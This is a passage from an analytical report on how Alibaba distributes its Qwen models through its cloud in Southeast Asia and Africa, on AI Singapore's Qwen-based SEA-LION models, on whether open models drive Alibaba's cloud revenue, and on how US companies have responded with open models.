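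A company that wants more control can rent a server from Alibaba Cloud and run the open weights on it. It pays for the server even when nobody is using the model, but it can choose the exact version, retrain it and keep its data on a machine it manages. The server has to be powerful, since one 27-billion-parameter model built on Qwen takes up about 55 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. That model generates 49 tokens a second for a single user on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Renting such a processor makes sense for a company with steady traffic, but much less for one that uses the model to read a few hundred invoices a day.

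The Apache 2.0 licence lets companies run Qwen's open weights on servers other than Alibaba's, including machines rented from Amazon. It also lets Amazon sell access to the models. Amazon has offered several Qwen3 models through Bedrock, its model service, since September 2025.

Since September 2026, partners have also been able to resell models under their own brand through Smart Studio, which Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced at its annual Apsara conference. Smart Studio gives partners the software to package, price and meter access to models and bill for it. A telephone company, for example, could use it to sell an AI service to business customers, who might not know that the service runs on Qwen. Alibaba says Smart Studio can process requests at up to six times the rate of standard open-source software on the same hardware, but doesn't name the software or the model used in the comparison.

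### The data centres

In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud had 107 availability zones in 31 regions. Each zone has its own power and network, so a failure in one doesn't stop the others. The company planned to open its first regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands within 12 months and to add data centres in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong, but it planned nothing in Africa. US chip rules could slow this expansion.

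The table shows where Alibaba Cloud runs in the two regions Rai mentions. The Southeast Asian figures come from Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones*. The figures for South Africa and Mozambique come from Data Center Dynamics' *BCX brings Alibaba Cloud to Mozambique*.

| Country | Location | Size | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | 4 zones | Alibaba Cloud |
| Malaysia | Kuala Lumpur | 3 zones | Alibaba Cloud |
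| Malaysia | Johor | 2 zones | Alibaba Cloud |
| Indonesia | Jakarta | 3 zones | Alibaba Cloud |
| Philippines | Manila | 2 zones | Alibaba Cloud |
| Thailand | Bangkok | 2 zones | Alibaba Cloud |
| South Africa | Johannesburg | 2 zones | BCX, a local partner |
| Mozambique | Maputo | 1 data centre | BCX |

Southeast Asia has 16 of the 40 zones that Alibaba lists outside China and Hong Kong, more than any other part of the world. Malaysia has the most, with five. Alibaba opened the Johor region there in 2026 and has invested in the country since 2017, according to Alibaba Cloud.

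Amazon, Microsoft and Google have cloud regions in many of the same Southeast Asian countries as Alibaba. By mid-2025 Amazon had regions in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, Microsoft had them in Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia, and Google had them in Singapore and Indonesia. Microsoft and Google had also announced regions in Thailand, and Google had announced one in Malaysia. The Philippines was the only Southeast Asian country where Alibaba had a cloud region and none of the three US companies did.

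Microsoft entered South Africa's cloud market in March 2019 and Amazon followed in April 2020, according to Burbidge (2023) in *Alibaba's silver lining*. Alibaba's partner opened its service there in October 2023. Google had announced a South African region a year earlier and now sells cloud services in the country too.

Alibaba's regions therefore give it a reach that specialist developers such as Moonshot lack, but not one that Google lacks.

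Alibaba Cloud doesn't offer every product in every region, so a nearby region may not run Qwen. For instance, it launched Qwen3.7-Max for international customers in Model Studio's Singapore region, so a company in Manila might have to use a model in Singapore even though Alibaba has two zones in Manila. The extra network delay hardly matters for a chatbot, because it is a fraction of a second and a long answer takes several seconds to write. The model's location matters much more to a bank or ministry that has to keep its data in the country.

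### Singapore's SEA-LION models

The best-documented use of Qwen in Southeast Asia is by AI Singapore, a national research programme. Its SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models are existing open models adapted to languages that are rare in most training data, such as Burmese and Tamil. In November 2025 Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which AI Singapore had built on Qwen3-32B.

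AI Singapore moved away from Meta when it adopted Qwen, as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports, but it was never tied to one supplier. It had built version 3 of its SEA-LION model on both Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. It built version 4 on Gemma 3 as well as Qwen3, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports a fourth base, the Swiss model Apertus.

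AI Singapore continued pretraining Qwen3-32B on about 100 billion tokens of text in Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, according to its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025). That is less than 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba had used for pretraining, which shows how much work an open base model saves. AI Singapore then trained the model on about eight million question-and-answer pairs. It supplied the regional data and ran the evaluation, while Alibaba provided the base model and technical help with post-training.

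Alibaba Cloud also lists a new tokenizer among the upgrades. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and a good one needs fewer tokens for the same sentence. But according to AI Singapore's description, the model uses Qwen3's default tokenizer, so this upgrade came with the base model.

**The SEA-HELM result.** SEA-HELM is a set of tests of how well models handle Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Native speakers help to build it, and where possible the test material is original writing in each language instead of translated English. The score adjusts for guessing. On questions with four possible answers, for example, random guesses would be right 25% of the time, so a model that gets 70% right would score

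(70 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 60%

The benchmark then averages the results by task, by type of skill and by language. Each language counts equally in the overall score, however many people speak it.

Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, but does not give its score. AI Singapore both built the model and runs the leaderboard. The rank is still useful for comparing base models, because AI Singapore had less reason to favour one of its own versions over another. It had trained the Gemma version on about 500 billion regional tokens, five times as many as the Qwen version. If both versions were on the leaderboard, the Qwen version ranked higher with much less extra training, although the Gemma version is slightly smaller and its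 training covered more languages.

Older results support the same conclusion. *SEA-LION* (2025), AI Singapore's paper on version 3, compares base models on tests in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil.

| Model | Before AI Singapore's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.37 | 41.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.48 | 48.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.98 | not in the comparison |

Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the three models, scored slightly higher without regional training than the Llama version did with it. AI Singapore therefore had a good technical reason to replace Llama. Replacing Gemma would have been harder to justify, particularly for Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages. Gemma-2-9B scored 53.26 on the Tamil tests, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.60.

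Alibaba Cloud says that Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 can run on a consumer laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, but this is true only of a quantised version. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT-4BIT*, the full model needs 61 gigabytes, the 8-bit version 32 and the 4-bit version 19. The 8-bit version would leave no memory for other software, so in practice the claim applies to the 4-bit version. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* makes the same laptop claim for the Gemma version, so hardware doesn't explain the choice of Qwen either.

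Leslie Teo, who leads AI Singapore's AI products work, said the collaboration would help provide developers, companies and public institutions with AI that is open, affordable and locally relevant. Alibaba emphasised the number of languages in Qwen3's training data. Google said the same team had used Gemma because its 27B size was convenient and its tokenizer needed no changes. None of them mentioned cloud regions. Alibaba Cloud's local office may have helped arrange the technical support. But AI Singapore could have used Qwen3-32B without it, and anyone can download the resulting model for free.

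AI Singapore used Qwen again in May 2026, building version 4.5 on Qwen3.6-27B. In July, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) described Singapore as one of the first battlegrounds between leading US and Chinese AI companies. Two months later, AI Singapore published a version built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

The Nvidia version's base, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, started out weak in some languages, scoring 4.98 in Burmese and 21.83 in Tamil on an updated SEA-HELM, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). Further training raised those scores to 31.35 and 56.35, and the overall score from 49.30 to 63.44. Nemotron's tokenizer remained a handicap because it needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. AI Singapore evidently doesn't choose a base only for its initial strength in regional languages.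 Technical help from the supplier may also matter, since the results table lists the model under both AI Singapore and Nvidia. If so, the support that won Alibaba a project in 2025 didn't secure it a lasting role.

### Customers in Indonesia and Malaysia

Lion Parcel, an Indonesian delivery company, uses Qwen to read documents in its finance department. Staff used to copy the information by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes. The company now sends the documents to Qwen-VL-Plus through Model Studio and pays by the token. Its head of IT, Probosetyo Krishna, says this has improved accuracy and saved time and money, but Alibaba's announcement includes no figures.

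Lion Parcel is a good example of what Rai describes, an enterprise customer in Southeast Asia that gets Qwen through Alibaba's cloud. It processes documents with the model through the API, which adds nothing to Qwen's downloads.

The other named customers are weaker evidence of Qwen use. Loomi Entertainment Group, in Malaysia, generates video on Model Studio, but with Alibaba's Wan and HappyHorse models instead of Qwen. Alibaba and Loomi have also held two hackathons and trained more than 100 content creators. GoTo, a large Indonesian technology group, moved half of its infrastructure to Alibaba Cloud, according to Computer Weekly. That makes it an important cloud customer but doesn't show that it uses Qwen.

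In May 2026, Alibaba and two local organisations started a programme in Singapore to teach more than 1,000 small businesses and students to use AI, including Qwen and Wan. The figure Alibaba announced is a training target, not a number of users, though such programmes may bring in customers later.

Some of Alibaba's customers in the region are probably Chinese companies with operations abroad. Chen Jing, an analyst interviewed in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026), says that Chinese cloud providers used to serve mainly such companies and now compete for local ones too. As a local customer, Lion Parcel is therefore more significant than its size suggests. Growth in Alibaba's Southeast Asian cloud business also doesn't necessarily reflect growing local demand for Qwen.

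### Africa

Rai names no African customer and gives no figure for African use. Alibaba's announcements and the trade press describe a cloud business in parts of Africa but contain very little about Qwen.

The business began with BCX, a large South African IT company owned by the telecoms group Telkom. In October 2022 BCX won exclusive rights to distribute Alibaba Cloud's services in South Africa. ITWeb Africa's *Alibaba Cloud’s strategic move to gain foothold in Africa* quotes a BCX executive, Julian Liebenberg, saying Alibaba had already worked through partners in other parts of the Middle East and Africa. A year after the deal, BCX opened the Africa Local Public Cloud, which uses Alibaba's technology in two Johannesburg data centres. It has since added the one in Maputo and planned another in Cape Town.

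BCX's main selling points are that customers' data stays in the country and that they pay in rand, so a fall in the currency doesn't raise their bill. Neither the reports on BCX's data centres nor BCX's own description of the service mentions Qwen or any other AI model, though a partner like BCX could sell Qwen too, and Smart Studio looks well suited to it. BCX opened the service only two months after Alibaba released its first open Qwen models, so it can't have planned the business around them.

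Alibaba's list of public regions doesn't include Johannesburg or Maputo. That can't be only because a partner runs them, since the list includes a partner-run region in Riyadh.

Alibaba added a smaller service of its own in South Africa in August 2025 (date from TechAfrica News, 2025). It places computing and storage inside internet providers' data centres, close to users. In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud cited Qwen3 as a recent achievement and said that Alibaba hopes to bring its AI models to Africa. It also listed banking, retail and manufacturing among the industries it has worked with in South Africa, but did not name any companies or say whether any of them used Qwen.

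Alibaba's most prominent African project is in Senegal, where it built a cloud for the 2026 Youth Olympic Games in Dakar. It is a private cloud, meaning that it serves a single client. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Cloud Powers Africa’s First Olympic Event* (2026), it handles broadcasting, tickets and electronic visas, and Senegal will turn it into a national cloud after the Games. The government could later run Qwen on it, though the article doesn't mention any such plan. Senegal still has no Alibaba public cloud site, where customers would share the machines.

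Companies elsewhere in Africa can use Alibaba's API through data centres on other continents. This can slow responses and may require companies to send data across borders, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Alibaba Cloud launches an AI built to run long, multi-tool enterprise workflows* (2026). When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, the site asked whether the model would be available through local partners or an African cloud region. Alibaba hadn't replied before the article appeared.

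Rai's claim could be literally true, since some African companies may well pay Alibaba for Qwen, but there is little public evidence for it. Alibaba names an Indonesian company that uses Qwen and describes how the company uses it, but nothing comparable supports the claim about Africa.

### Does cloud use add downloads?

Rai says that Alibaba "bolstered" a self-reinforcing cycle by distributing Qwen through its cloud. Some later coverage made the claim stronger. In South Korea, *구글·메타 제쳤다"⋯中 알리바바 AI '큐웬', 6개월 만에 다운로드 30억회 돌파* (설, 2026) presents cloud sales in Southeast Asia and Africa as one way Alibaba rapidly gained users but, like Rai, gives no figures. Any users gained this way would have raised the download count only if their use led somebody to request files from the Hub.

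**Rented servers** are the most direct route. A new server needs a copy of the model, which a program such as vLLM downloads from the Hub by default. In AI Singapore's instructions for running version 4.5, one command starts the model in a container, a sealed software package that begins empty each time, and connects it to a folder on the server that stores earlier downloads. The parameters then don't have to be downloaded again, although a check for updates can still count as a download.

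To account for a tenth of Qwen's 292 million monthly downloads on the Hub, servers on Alibaba Cloud would have had to make nearly a million counted requests a day. Alibaba Cloud says it has more than five million business customers. If 1% of them ran open Qwen models, each would need to make about 20 counted requests a day. A company that starts and stops servers automatically could easily do that, so these figures alone don't rule out Alibaba Cloud as the source of a tenth of the downloads.

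Many of Alibaba Cloud's servers can't add much to Qwen's download count on Hugging Face. About 60% of its zones are in mainland China, which has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and customers there can use ModelScope instead. A download by a server in Jakarta counts the same whether the company rents the server from Alibaba or Amazon. Automatic requests from rented servers may well be a large part of Qwen's total, but they would support crediting Alibaba's distribution only if an unusually large share came from Alibaba Cloud. Hugging Face could probably estimate that share from the requests' network addresses, but it would have to publish the result for others to use it.

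A developer might test a small Qwen model at home before her employer pays for a larger one through the API, or learn about Qwen through the API and then download it. Alibaba's training courses and hackathons could encourage both, but they would have to reach far more people to affect Qwen's download total. If all 1,000 participants in the Singapore programme downloaded Qwen 20 times, they would add 20,000 downloads, about as many as Qwen receives on the Hub every three minutes. Many participants may never download a model, because the programme also gives them access to Alibaba's hosted services.

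Qwen-SEA-LION is the clearest example of Alibaba Cloud helping to create a Qwen derivative. It adds a few models to Qwen's derivative count, but AI Singapore publishes complete copies under its own name, so the Hub counts their downloads under AI Singapore rather than Alibaba. The 32B model's page on Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, appears to show just 94 downloads. Far more people may have downloaded it from the Hub, but even that would barely change Alibaba's download count.

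Alibaba's presence in Singapore could still have an indirect effect if a national programme's choice of Qwen persuades other developers in the region to try it. SeaLLM 3, another family of models for Southeast Asian languages, also started from Qwen, but it is weaker evidence of outside interest because Alibaba's own research academy made it.

Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from ModelScope, so Alibaba Cloud customers who get models there can't explain a lead on Hugging Face. Their downloads might count toward Alibaba's figure of three billion. But that figure is almost certainly an all-time total, and Qwen's all-time downloads on Hugging Face were probably close to three billion by then, so ModelScope would account for little of it.

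The timing doesn't support the cloud explanation either. Alibaba Cloud had 89 availability zones when BCX expanded to Mozambique in 2024, and it reported the same number in August 2025. In roughly the same period, from July 2024 to September 2025, Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 7% to 29%. Alibaba might have added servers and customers within its existing zones, but it hardly expanded geographically, so geographic expansion can't have caused the rise.

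A better test will be to compare Qwen's downloads in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands before and after the new regions open there. Researchers would need download figures by country and would have to separate companies that use local servers from those that merely rent a server there.

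## Do free models bring Alibaba revenue?

Alibaba's cloud revenue is growing at its fastest rate in more than five years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, partly credits the free Qwen models. They probably bring in customers, although Alibaba hasn't published how many. But customers in China want more AI computing than Alibaba can supply, so most of the recent growth would probably have happened without the free models.

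### From a free download to a cloud bill

A free model earns hosting revenue for Alibaba only if four things happen:

1. A developer chooses an open Qwen model over a rival's.
2. The project gets past the trial stage and handles enough work to need servers.
3. The company rents computing instead of running the model on machines it owns.
4. It rents from Alibaba and not from another cloud company.

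Suppose 10,000 companies try Qwen. If a fifth of them put it into regular use, half of those rent computing power, and a fifth of the renters choose Alibaba, Alibaba gains 200 customers. These proportions are invented, but halving any one of them would halve the number of customers.

The small models behind Qwen's download lead are the least likely to bring in cloud revenue, because their users have the least need for a cloud. In Lambert and Brand's May lists, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had 88% of Qwen's downloads, and many of these models run on a laptop or an office computer. Almost everyone who wants to use Qwen3.8-Max, however, has to pay a host, because it has 2.4 trillion parameters. On that basis, Alibaba had a better commercial reason to open its largest model than its smallest ones, though it has kept the successor, Qwen4-Max, closed.

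Alibaba may also earn nothing from customers who pay to use Qwen, because other cloud companies, such as Amazon, can sell access to openly licensed Qwen models without paying Alibaba. Other Chinese developers face the same problem. Z.ai's GLM models accounted for more than 60% of the open-weight tokens in figures from Databricks, a US data company, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026).

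Alibaba benefits from this freedom too. Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of Alibaba's August results call, records Wu saying that Alibaba's newest servers were running both Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 for paying customers. According to the summary, Alibaba's own models still bring in most of its revenue from model services, but other companies' models bring in a fair amount and earn similar margins. A customer who switches from Qwen to Kimi therefore costs Alibaba little as long as they stay on its platform. But Alibaba can also profit from open models that other companies paid to train, which weakens the case for giving away its own.

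Wu answers that Alibaba designs its chips and models to work together, which lowers the cost of computing. If so, Alibaba could host Qwen more cheaply than its rivals. That would help most with customers who are still choosing a cloud provider, and less with companies that already keep their data and software on Amazon's cloud.

### The results for July to September 2026

The table's September-quarter figures come from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026), and its June-quarter figures come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Amounts are in billions of renminbi (RMB), and RMB 1 billion is about $150 million.

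| | June quarter | September quarter | September quarter against a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cloud and Compute Services: revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 | up 53% |
| of which AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 | at least doubled |
| AI Cloud and Compute Services: adjusted profit | 5.6 | 8.8 | up 121% |
| AI Labs and Applications: revenue | 3.3 | 4.4 | up 51% |
| AI Labs and Applications: adjusted profit | −13.9 | −10.5 | loss tripled |
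| Capital spending, whole group | 67.7 | 50.5 | up 60% |
| Free cash flow, whole group | −44.7 | −34.5 | outflow up 58% |

AI Cloud and Compute Services combines Alibaba Cloud with T-Head, the group's chip designer. Its revenue comes from storage and databases as well as AI, and includes sales to other parts of Alibaba. In the June quarter, external customers brought in an estimated RMB 35.4 billion, 35% of it from AI-related products. The other RMB 13 billion or so came from within the group, presumably including the laboratories that train Qwen.

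External revenue is therefore a better guide to demand, and it grew 64% in the September quarter. Recurring external revenue, which excludes sales of computing equipment, grew 67%. Alibaba attributed this largely to customers adopting AI-related products, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*.

**AI-related products** are rented AI computing, model services and AI applications. Their revenue includes what a carmaker pays to rent processors for training its own driving software, as well as what a shop pays per token to use Qwen. This revenue has at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row, and it rose by 45% from June to September.

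Wu said on the November results call that AI-related products brought in 49% of recurring external cloud revenue, or more than $10 billion a year, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with June's 35%, which was a share of all external cloud revenue, apparently including equipment. The comparable figure for September is about 40%, if external customers supplied the same proportion of the unit's revenue in both quarters. Alibaba had reported 30% for the March quarter, so the share has probably been rising by about five points a quarter.

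**Adjusted profit** here means adjusted EBITA, which is profit before interest, tax and some other costs, such as staff share awards and write-downs. It still counts the falling value of servers as a cost, which matters for a business that buys so many. The cloud unit's adjusted profit was 14.5% of its revenue.

**AI Labs and Applications** contains the laboratories that develop Alibaba's models, the consumer Qwen app, and QwenWork, an AI agent for offices. Alibaba attributes the larger loss to spending on improving its AI and to the cost of running the Qwen app. The loss isn't a good measure of what the free models cost, because Alibaba would have to train most of its models even if it kept them all closed, and it counts revenue from model services under the cloud unit. The main cost of opening a model may be the API sales that Alibaba loses to other hosts, and those lost sales don't appear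 in its accounts.

**Capital spending** goes mostly on data centres and the chips and servers inside them. *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026) lists Alibaba's reasons for the increase: faster expansion, more expensive chip components, more general-purpose processors for AI agents, and the timing of purchases. Timing can move a lot of spending from one quarter to the next, so the fall since June doesn't necessarily mean Alibaba is cutting back.

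**Free cash flow** is roughly the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. Alibaba's was negative because its operations brought in RMB 15.7 billion and its capital spending was RMB 50.5 billion. *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the outflow would have been larger if cloud customers hadn't paid more in advance.

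The cloud unit's profit and the laboratories' loss add up to a loss of RMB 1.7 billion, compared with RMB 8.2 billion in June. Alibaba's e-commerce business made RMB 38.9 billion in the September quarter, more than the whole group's adjusted profit of RMB 32.6 billion. In August Alibaba also sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI. Online shopping and investors are therefore helping to pay for Qwen. If Alibaba keeps publishing free models for the sake of cloud income, it must mainly be for income it expects in future.

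### What Alibaba does not disclose

Alibaba doesn't publish how much revenue comes from customers who started with an open Qwen model, or how much of its AI revenue comes from Qwen. It also doesn't split cloud revenue between China and overseas, though it does for e-commerce.

On the August results call, Wu said that model and application services were bringing in more than RMB 16 billion a year. AI-related products as a whole were bringing in about RMB 72 billion a year in the September quarter, which includes August. If Alibaba counts both figures in the same way, model and application services made up a little over a fifth of AI revenue, and most of the rest must have been rented computing.

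The RMB 16 billion includes revenue from closed Qwen models and from other companies' models. Even the full amount was only about 7% of the cloud unit's revenue, but it is growing quickly. Alibaba's target for the end of 2026 is RMB 30 billion a year. In March, MarketBeat reported that token use on Model Studio had increased sixfold in three months and that Wu expected model services to become the cloud unit's largest product.

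It's harder to estimate how much of the rented computing involves Qwen. A company that runs its own copy of an open Qwen model on Alibaba's processors is the kind of customer Joe Tsai described in Dubai, but its payments fall into the same category as those of a laboratory that rents the processors to train a competing model. Alibaba may not always know whether a customer is using Qwen.

The best clue about overseas revenue is which customers Wu mentions. On a call in November, he described strong demand from AI laboratories and from Chinese industry, including large state-owned companies, carmakers, manufacturers, and robotics and biotechnology firms. He didn't mention foreign customers in that part of the call. The market estimate that Alibaba cites, from the research firm Omdia, also covers China. It puts Alibaba Cloud's share of the country's AI cloud market at 38.1% in 2025, the largest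 of any company, but doesn't separate customers who use Qwen from those who don't.

### Open models or general demand?

In August, just after telling investors about the three billion downloads, Wu said Alibaba believed that "a thriving open-source model ecosystem drives greater demand for our cloud computing services". He gave no figures for the extra demand.

The timing over the past year fits this claim. External cloud revenue grew by 29% in the September quarter of 2025, then by 35%, 40%, 45% and 64% in the next four quarters. Over the same year, Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 29% to 51%.

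The match is worse over a longer period. Thirteen quarters of at least doubling means Alibaba's AI revenue was already growing this fast in the second half of 2023, when Qwen had only just appeared. Qwen had only 7% of downloads even in July 2024. Growth is easier from a small base, but these early customers can't have chosen Alibaba because Qwen was the most popular open family.

The latest jump in revenue also did not follow a recent jump in downloads. AI revenue rose by 45% between the June and September quarters, while downloads from Alibaba's own repositories were slightly lower in September than in an average month earlier in the year. A company may take a year to get from a first trial to a large cloud bill, so the revenue could partly reflect downloads in 2025. That delay also makes Wu's claim very hard to test with these figures.

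Tencent sells cloud services in the same market as Alibaba but has no model among the 70 most downloaded in Lambert and Brand's lists. Its cloud revenue still rose 35% in the September quarter, which Global Times attributes to demand for AI. A Chinese cloud company can evidently grow quickly without popular open models.

Alibaba still grew much faster than Tencent. Qwen could be part of the reason, as could Alibaba's own chips or its earlier spending on data centres. Tencent's capital spending in the quarter was higher, at RMB 65.1 billion, according to the Chinese business writer 王 (*外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, 2026). But Alibaba had spent RMB 67.7 billion the quarter before, and new servers take time to earn money.

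The shortage of computing capacity is a stronger reason to doubt that free models are causing the current growth. Alibaba told investors in August that the shortage would last until at least 2030, and that processors it bought in 2018 were still running at full capacity. If Alibaba can rent out every processor it installs, a new customer who comes through Qwen mostly takes capacity that somebody else would have paid for. Revenue then depends on how quickly Alibaba can add processors and how much it can charge for them.

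Good models might still let Alibaba charge more. On the August call, Alibaba argued that having its own strong models helped it get more value from each processor and set prices when customers renewed their contracts. This is plausible, but it isn't a reason to give the models away. A closed Qwen model would help at least as much, because customers couldn't get it from Amazon.

Free models should matter more to Alibaba's revenue once computing is plentiful and cloud companies have to compete for customers. Developers who know Qwen and have software that works with it might then be easier to win. For now, the open releases look more like a long-term bet on those customers than the source of current growth. The bet could fail if developers have moved to another model family by then, or if they keep running Qwen on servers outside Alibaba's cloud.

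Qwen's reputation might also win Alibaba business that doesn't involve downloads. Wu told investors in November that Apple would launch AI features integrated with Qwen for its Chinese users in December. He didn't say how much Apple was paying or whether the open models had influenced its choice.

### The targets for 2030

In March 2026 Alibaba set a goal of more than $100 billion a year in external revenue from cloud and AI within five years, according to VectorShift's *2026 q3 summary*. In November Wu confirmed the figure for the 2030 calendar year, with a profit margin above 20%.

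External customers probably paid the cloud unit about RMB 45 billion in the September quarter, if their share of its revenue was the same as in the June quarter. That is about $27 billion a year. To reach $100 billion in 2030, external revenue would have to grow about 40% a year on average. At 30% a year, it would reach about $74 billion.

Alibaba's own near-term forecast is close to what it needs, but no longer comfortably above it. Wu said in November that cloud revenue should grow by 30–45% in the next financial year, which starts in April 2027. 王 describes this as a cut from 50%, while Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) presents the range as unchanged. Wu cited new export controls on computing and uncertain supplies, and said Alibaba might also lower its long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. He expects growth to exceed 50% again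 in the second half of 2028, as T-Head produces more chips.

Rapid growth also makes it harder for Alibaba to stop using up cash. On the August call, Alibaba explained the problem with a simple rule. Its AI equipment earns back its cost in about three years, so equipment that cost RMB 300 billion would bring in about RMB 100 billion a year. Expanding by a third would cost the same RMB 100 billion, leaving no cash over, and any faster growth would produce an outflow. In general, if equipment takes T years to pay for itself, the fastest growth it can fund is

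g = 1 ÷ T

With a payback time of 2.5 years, the limit rises from 33% to 40%. The rule ignores the cost of replacing servers, which Alibaba expects to last five years, so the real limit is probably lower. Even so, the rule shows why a cloud business growing by 53% can be profitable and still need money from the rest of the group.

Alibaba plans to shorten the payback time mainly by using more of T-Head's chips in place of those it buys. It had spent half of its three-year, RMB 380 billion investment plan by the end of June. 饶 reports that spending will be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, but Yicai Global reports Wu as saying that Alibaba is already moving past the peak. Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

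## How US companies have responded with open models

At the end of 2022, before Alibaba had released any Qwen models, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had up to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. In 2025 Chinese models had 44.2% and US models 27.9%, counting only downloads in a model's first year. US companies have since released several strong open models, but mostly in sizes that account for few of Qwen's downloads.

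### Llama's decline and the chip makers

Until mid-2025, the US lead depended mainly on Llama. By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, less than four months after Meta released Llama 4. Llama 4 did badly, and all 16 Llama models in the May 2026 lists belong to Llama 2 or Llama 3. Llama 4's models have more than 100 billion parameters, and the tenth-ranked models in those size classes had fewer than four million downloads.

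US models had 723 million downloads by March 2026, and about two-thirds of those (476 million) were of Meta's older Llama models. The US total had roughly quadrupled in a year, but the Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold. Interconnects considered the West's position precarious because it depended on models that Meta no longer updated or supported.

Meta then went a year without a new model, according to *Life After Llama*. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 with closed weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes this as a clean break from Llama, which had received middling reactions from users and middling results in independent rankings.

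Chip makers partly filled the gap, mainly with models that show what their hardware can do. AI World counts more than 600 repositories from Nvidia in a year. Nvidia benefits if developers get used to running its models on its software and processors, even if it earns nothing from the models.

US companies released many open models, but most were not very large. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest American open release had under 130 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest Chinese releases.

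### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, under Apache 2.0 in the second half of 2025. They are the best evidence that a company can win many users without a broad catalogue. By 23 May 2026, gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads and gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, each the most in its size class. Their average of 53 million was slightly higher than the 49 million average for Qwen's 27 models in the same lists.

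The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, also kept its early lead. After 180 days it had 21.5 million downloads, about 20 times as many as the tenth-placed model in its class had at the same age.

OpenAI's reputation presumably helped its open models, but they were also good. Interconnects places gpt-oss-120b only slightly behind MiniMax M2, then the leading open model on a combined index of tests. By the end of 2025, the two OpenAI models were getting about as many downloads a month as all of DeepSeek's models combined, or all of Mistral's.

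But a high score in a less popular size class doesn't bring many downloads. Qwen3-1.7B, the tenth most popular model between one and five billion parameters, has 39.4 million downloads, more than gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI would need similar success with much smaller models to challenge Qwen's lead in total downloads.

Other American newcomers have had fewer downloads combined than OpenAI's two models. Lambert and Brand put the newer and smaller US developers, mainly Nvidia, the nonprofit Ai2 and IBM, at roughly 56 million downloads from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding OpenAI. They compare this with Qwen's 942.1 million, about 17 times as many, but Qwen's total goes back to November 2023. Qwen gained about 617 million downloads from September to February alone, so 11 to 1 is a fairer estimate of the gap.

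### Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family includes Nano, with 30 billion parameters, and Super, with 120 billion. AI World lists Nemotron among the few Western alternatives to Chinese models that organisations can deploy commercially.

Nvidia's Super had 5.2 million downloads after 60 days, compared with 3.2 million for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at the same age. Nano had 3.0 million, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had 12.7 million. Like OpenAI, Nvidia did better in the size class where Qwen is weaker. Nvidia added Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 11 August 2026.

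Among American companies, Google has the range of open models most like Alibaba's. Its gemma-3-1b-it has 36.5 million downloads, ranking third in the smallest size class behind two Qwen models. Google's latest generation, Gemma 4, is released under the Apache 2.0 license and includes a 31B model that competes with Qwen's 27B models.

Rai's figure of 418 million downloads for Google in 2026 is the highest for any US company in these comparisons, but it is a poor measure of downloads of the popular Gemma models. The May lists include only three Google language models, which together had 71 million lifetime downloads. Most of the 418 million must therefore come from other Google models, perhaps including many that don't generate text.

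Quality may be part of Google's difficulty. When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) compared it with Google's Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B on 22 tests of ability. Qwen beat Gemma on 18 of them, despite being slightly smaller.

### Meta's return to open weights

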